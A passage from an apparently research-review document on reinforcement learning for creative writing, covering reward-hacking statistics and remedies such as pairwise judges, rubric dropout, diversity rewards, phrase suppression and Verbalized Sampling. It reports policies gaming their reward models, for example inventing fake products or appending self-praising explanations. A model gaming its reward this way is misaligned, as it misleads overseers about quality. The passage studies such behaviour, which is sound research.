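| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| No change | No change | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Only one changed | | Mixed | 126 |

"Collapse" here means that both scores fell, which is different from mode collapse. Since the policy's score fell even with its own judge, it is more natural to suspect the training method than the judge. When the two outside judges' scores move in opposite directions, Abahana adds the label "evaluator gaming", and a developer can't say whether the answer improved without first deciding which judge to trust. This happened in 3.9% of all 1,920 comparisons of individual answers, but in 14 of 31 comparisons of checkpoint averages, where small shifts can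 change the sign.

The categories are useful, but the counts are weak evidence that the policy hacked its reward. If both scores had moved at random, each of the four combinations of rises and falls would have appeared about 30 times, and the observed 37 is not far from that. Some individual cases do look like reward hacking. In one answer about tax software, the reward rose as the policy replaced TurboTax and H&R Block with the invented "UberTax" and "LyftTax", while Claude's score fell from 6 to 2.

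The study also found reward hacking on individual prompts in 3 of 12 settings where the averages showed none. Averages can hide such cases, but random movement would also produce some. DPO and the fine-tuned reference models showed no reward hacking, but neither score changed in 418 of their 512 comparisons, so there was little to detect. Subtracting the reward model's uncertainty from its score reduced the share of hacking under aggressive PPO from 14.5% to about 11%, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

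A run in which every story improved and every story ended with the dog would count as stable alignment.

### When the judge explains only part of the habit

Real results may not fit any one column of the first table. Suppose the matched stories show that the dog adds 0.15 points, not 0.36, and readers don't care about it either way. The judge is biased, but with $\beta = 0.1$ a bonus of 0.15 should raise the share of stories with the line only from 4% to 16%, and the policy writes it in 60%.

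The program may have enlarged the bonus. If it divides scores by their standard deviation, and that is 0.42 points for stories from the same prompt, then the 0.15 bonus counts as 0.36 and fully explains the 60%. In that case, the dog should reach a similar share whenever the developer repeats the run, and the top heroine's name should stay near 12%.

If the program doesn't divide, the dog could have become more common by chance early on, and training could then have reinforced it. Repeated runs would then vary widely, with the dog perhaps at 60% in one and 10% in another, and the variety of names would probably shrink too. The judge's small bonus would still make the dog more likely to win than most lines, but some runs might end their stories with a slamming door instead.

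## Remedies and which cause each one addresses

If a policy ends 60% of its stories with a barking dog, a developer can intervene at several points. A better judge would stop giving that ending extra points. A reward for variety would score 16 similar stories lower than 16 different ones. Filters and prompts can also change what the finished model writes, without more reinforcement learning.

### A judge that compares two texts

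*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced a reward model that scores one text at a time with a judge that compares two. The judge, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, writes criteria for the specific request, critiques both texts, and then scores each one. For each prompt, the training program picks one rollout from the group at random as a reference. Rollouts that beat it get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If nearly all the comparisons in a group come out the same way, the program skips that prompt.

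The policy trained with the old reward model and GRPO learned to append long explanations of how well its text met the request. These explanations had a mean length of 417, or 22% of the average response. With the new judge and the new algorithm, their mean length fell to 58, or under 5%. An outside reward model trained on human preferences scored the new policy 3.84 and the old one 2.83.

The old policy's responses had degenerated into gibberish but still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, compared with 8.29 for the new policy's. *LongWriter-Zero* got its high score on the same benchmark. In a second pair of runs, which started from a fine-tuned model, human evaluators saw no difference 120 times, and they preferred the new method 28 times and the old one 18 times, a gap that chance could easily produce.

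Jia and colleagues changed the judge and the algorithm together, so the gain may not come from the judge alone. Under the new +1 and −1 rule, a text that wins by a wide margin earns no more than one that barely wins, which could by itself have reduced the incentive to pile up explanations. They did not test the old reward model with this rule, which would help separate the two effects. The test is possible because the old model's scores also show which of two texts ranks higher. The new judge matched human choices on 57.5% of creative writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the old reward model, so greater accuracy on fixed texts doesn't explain the gain.

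*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) more cleanly compares a reward model with an LLM judge that follows written principles. It used each to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO to write Chinese greetings. The better judge depended on whether the model was first fine-tuned on examples. Without this step, training with the reward model did not converge, while training with the LLM judge raised the share of greetings for common occasions that human experts rated excellent from 57.6% to 95.0%. With it, the reward model did slightly better, at 94.6% compared with 93.0% for the LLM judge.

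None of these figures measures whether the texts resembled one another. Having the judge compare two texts doesn't reveal resemblance across prompts, because both texts answer the same prompt and the judge can't see how stories for other prompts end.

### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same habits at every step. When *Rubric Curriculum RL* trained policies on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, while performance on the criterion kept improving.

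The method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the untrained model compares every pair of stories in a group of eight, one criterion at a time. A story's reward on each criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.

The trained policy scored 7.52 for repeated word sequences, compared with 13.58 after ordinary rubric training and 11.51 for the untrained model. Its word choices also stayed nearly as unpredictable, keeping 93% of their original entropy, compared with 73% after ordinary training. Both measures cover only wording, so a policy could do well on them while repeating the same plot in different words.

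Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, vary the criteria at random instead. At each training step they ignore 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria, and they drop the same ones for every answer in a group so that the scores remain comparable. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the outside evaluator.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average outside score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The answers also stayed more varied, while ordinary training turned them into templates. But dropout only slowed the decline. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak of 67.5 would have given a better policy than training to the end with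 dropout, which finished near 53.

Some rubrics also repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria all reward tidy organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues found that dropping similar criteria together improved the outside score further.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* tested dropout and several versions of its own method on fiction. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each policy's stories to the untrained model's on two benchmarks.

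| Training | FictionBench | EQ-Bench Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary rubric with dropout | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Pairwise comparisons, fixed rubric | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| New criteria over time, no pairwise comparisons | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Both (the full method) | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| Full method with a KL penalty | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Full method with a bonus for unusual stories | 60.0% | 48.9% |

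Dropout improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on the other. Most of the full method's gain came from comparing stories in pairs. Small differences in score mean little here, because three random orderings of the criteria gave EQ-Bench results from 51.4% to 72.1%. The KL penalty removed nearly all of the improvement on FictionBench.

New criteria don't correct the model that applies them. If a judge scores stories higher for containing "quiet", whether it is judging atmosphere, voice or emotion, the word keeps its advantage when the criteria change. Dropout doesn't correct the judge either. Yang and colleagues show that, averaged over the random choices of what to drop, it leaves the direction of training unchanged and mainly adds noise to rewards that depend on a single criterion.

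### Penalties for faults that a program can check

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLMR*, combine a reward model for writing quality with a second model that checks explicit instructions, such as a word limit. Instead of a fixed half point per fault, as in Dynalize, Liao and colleagues calculate a penalty for each group that always puts violations below the average:

$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}{n-k}$$

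Here $n$ is the number of texts in the group, $k$ the number that break an instruction, $r_{\max}$ the highest score among those $k$, and $\gamma$ how far below the group's average those $k$ must score. Suppose three texts score 8, 8 and 3, the second is over the word limit, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is then 4, which lowers the second text's score to 4 and the average to 5. A half-point penalty would have left the second text at 7.5, well above average.

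The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on WritingBench and on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions.

| Training | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Writing reward alone | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Plain average of the two rewards | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| Calculated penalty | 7.34 | 87.1% |
| Calculated penalty and filtering | 7.93 | 86.7% |

The filter discards groups in which every text scores very high or very low, or every text breaks an instruction. It accounted for about three quarters of the WritingBench gain over the plain average, so the penalty had a smaller effect on writing quality, though it did improve instruction following. The combined method also kept responses from getting longer, whereas training on the writing reward alone pushed their average length past 1,400 tokens.

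A barking dog in a story doesn't break any instruction, so this method would leave it alone unless the developer already knew about it and added a rule against it. Even then, the filter would discard any group in which every story had the dog.

### Averaging several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces errors that they don't share. Suppose three judges give the held-breath line bonuses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The average is 0.2, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the line would go from 2% of stories to about 13%, instead of 75% with the first judge alone.

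Using several judges does not, however, remove the errors they all share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but failed to prevent several real cases of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of models graded a policy's answers to school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. The policy had apparently found strategies that all the evaluators rewarded.

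### Rewarding difference as well as quality

A policy trained with a sound judge can still collapse to one story, so some methods change the reward. MARA and inverse probability scaling favour rarer answers. DARLING, one of the two group rewards that Albalak and colleagues describe, multiplies a text's quality by the share of other texts in its group that differ from it in meaning. It comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025).

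Suppose four lighthouse stories score 9, 9, 8 and 7, and the first two tell the same story about a drowned wife. Each of the first two differs from two of the other three stories, so its reward is $9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 6$. The other two keep their 8 and 7. The mean reward is 6.75, so training discourages the repeated story even though the judge scored it highest.

If the quality score can be negative, as a reward model's can, multiplication would reward weak stories for being alike. A story that scores −2 keeps that score if it is unique, but rises to −1.33 if it has one duplicate in a group of four. Albalak and colleagues avoid this in their other diversity reward by first converting the quality score to a number between 0 and 1.

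They also argue that a writing model trained this way may only produce variations on the same familiar answers. Their alternative, creative priming, leaves the writing model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short piece of guidance for each prompt. The second model earns a high reward if the resulting answers are good, differ from one another and differ from what the writing model produces without guidance.

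They sampled 64 answers per prompt and counted those that were good, novel and distinct from one another. Priming produced 22.8 such answers on average, while the two methods that trained the writing model directly produced 16.4 and 7.6. The comparison favours priming somewhat, because "novel" meant far from the model's usual answers, and only priming had a reward for that. But guidance trained for a small Qwen model also made four commercial models produce 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, with slightly higher quality. This suggests that finished models can still produce much of the missing variety.

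A policy can exploit a measure of difference just as it can exploit a judge. If a program compares numerical representations of meaning, adding a digression on tax law to one story and on mushrooms to another could make the two stories look more different. Multiplying the difference score by a quality score prevents this only if the judge gives lower scores to stories with digressions. A policy could also learn 16 stock plots and reuse them for every prompt, so the stories within each group would look varied.

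*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation, warns that a model may over-exploit a diversity bonus at the expense of its main task. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, adding a bonus for stories with unusual internal representations cut the FictionBench win rate from 73.9% to 60.0%. The policy may have learned easy ways to earn the bonus, or the bonus may have diluted the reward for quality. The joke-writing policy is a clearer case of exploitation, since its rubric gave credit for originality and it produced absurdities that resembled one another.

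### Suppressing overused phrases

Reinforcement learning makes some texts much more probable but rarely eliminates the alternatives. A policy that ends 60% of its stories with the dog still ends 40% some other way, and the judge is not used after training. A developer can therefore restore some variety without finding out why it disappeared.

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compare 2,000 of a model's stories with human writing to find overused phrases. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. Their sampler checks for banned phrases as the model writes. When one appears in full, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. If the ban is set below full strength, the model can still use "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries, where no other word fits.

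The sampler removed every banned phrase without lowering the quality score, but it cut writing speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. Paech and colleagues therefore also train the suppression into the model. Each time the sampler goes back, the program records the rejected token and several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia" or "Freya" in place of "Elara". Training raises the scores of the alternatives above that of the rejected token by a set margin and then stops. It also keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. The table compares this method, called FTPO, with DPO on the same data.

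| Gemma 3 12B | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 banned phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 banned phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 banned phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 banned phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

GPT-5 graded the quality, and the variety score is relative to the original model. FTPO left the range of vocabulary almost unchanged, so it removes particular habits without making the writing more varied overall. A list of phrases also can't prevent repeated plots.

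Banning a model's favourite word can make its next favourite more common. If a model names 60% of its heroines Elara and 20% Lyra, and splits the rest among 20 other names, banning Elara alone raises Lyra to 50%. FTPO reduces this risk by promoting several alternatives at once. The software's settings still include extra rounds to "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned".

How often this happens is unclear, because the removal rates count only phrases on the original list. One result suggests that the replacements are not as bad. When Paech and colleagues compared the most overused words and phrases of many models, the FTPO version of Gemma was closer to human authors than any other model they tested. However, the comparison used the order of the words and phrases on each list, not how heavily each model overused them.

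Suppression also doesn't protect later versions of the model. Suppose a developer reduces the share of stories with the dog from 60% to 6%, then resumes reinforcement learning with the same judge and the same $\beta$, using the corrected model as the new reference model. The judge's bonus again multiplies the dog's odds of appearing by 36, which raises its share to about 70% of stories at the optimum.

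### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling, the prompting method Zhang and colleagues propose, needs no access to the model's weights. The user asks for five stories instead of one and has the model state the probability of each. In a stronger version, the user asks only for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.10, and lowering the threshold increases variety.

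Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by proposing that the typical response depends on the request. The most typical response to a request for one joke is the best-known joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities typically produces a spread of jokes closer to what the model learned in pretraining. To check this, they had Claude Sonnet 4 list US states with probabilities, and the average over ten trials closely matched how often each state appears in a large body of web text.

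In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary request. Human raters also noticed the difference. The table shows their average ratings of how much pairs of texts differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer per request | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
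| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Almost all of the gain for jokes came from asking for several at once, while most of the gain for poems and stories came from asking for probabilities.

With Tulu 3, the method kept about 67% of the pretrained model's variety in poems after preference training, compared with 24% for ordinary requests. This suggests that a prompt can't recover all the lost variety. The poems were about as good as those from other prompting methods, but the basic version lowered quality somewhat compared with ordinary requests, and more in smaller models. Versions that added a reasoning step or spread the request over several turns improved quality in the larger models.

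The printed examples show a benefit and a limit of Verbalized Sampling. Asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three times about a woman called Elara who vanishes from her partner's bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's email, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapses mid-song. The plots differ, but two of the stories use the "not X but Y" construction, which Paech and colleagues count among the habits of AI prose. The star's end "wasn't a violent explosion" but "just a gentle fade", and the DJ's music stops with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence". Paech and colleagues' sampler can remove this construction by matching the pattern, so combining the two methods could vary the plots and suppress it.
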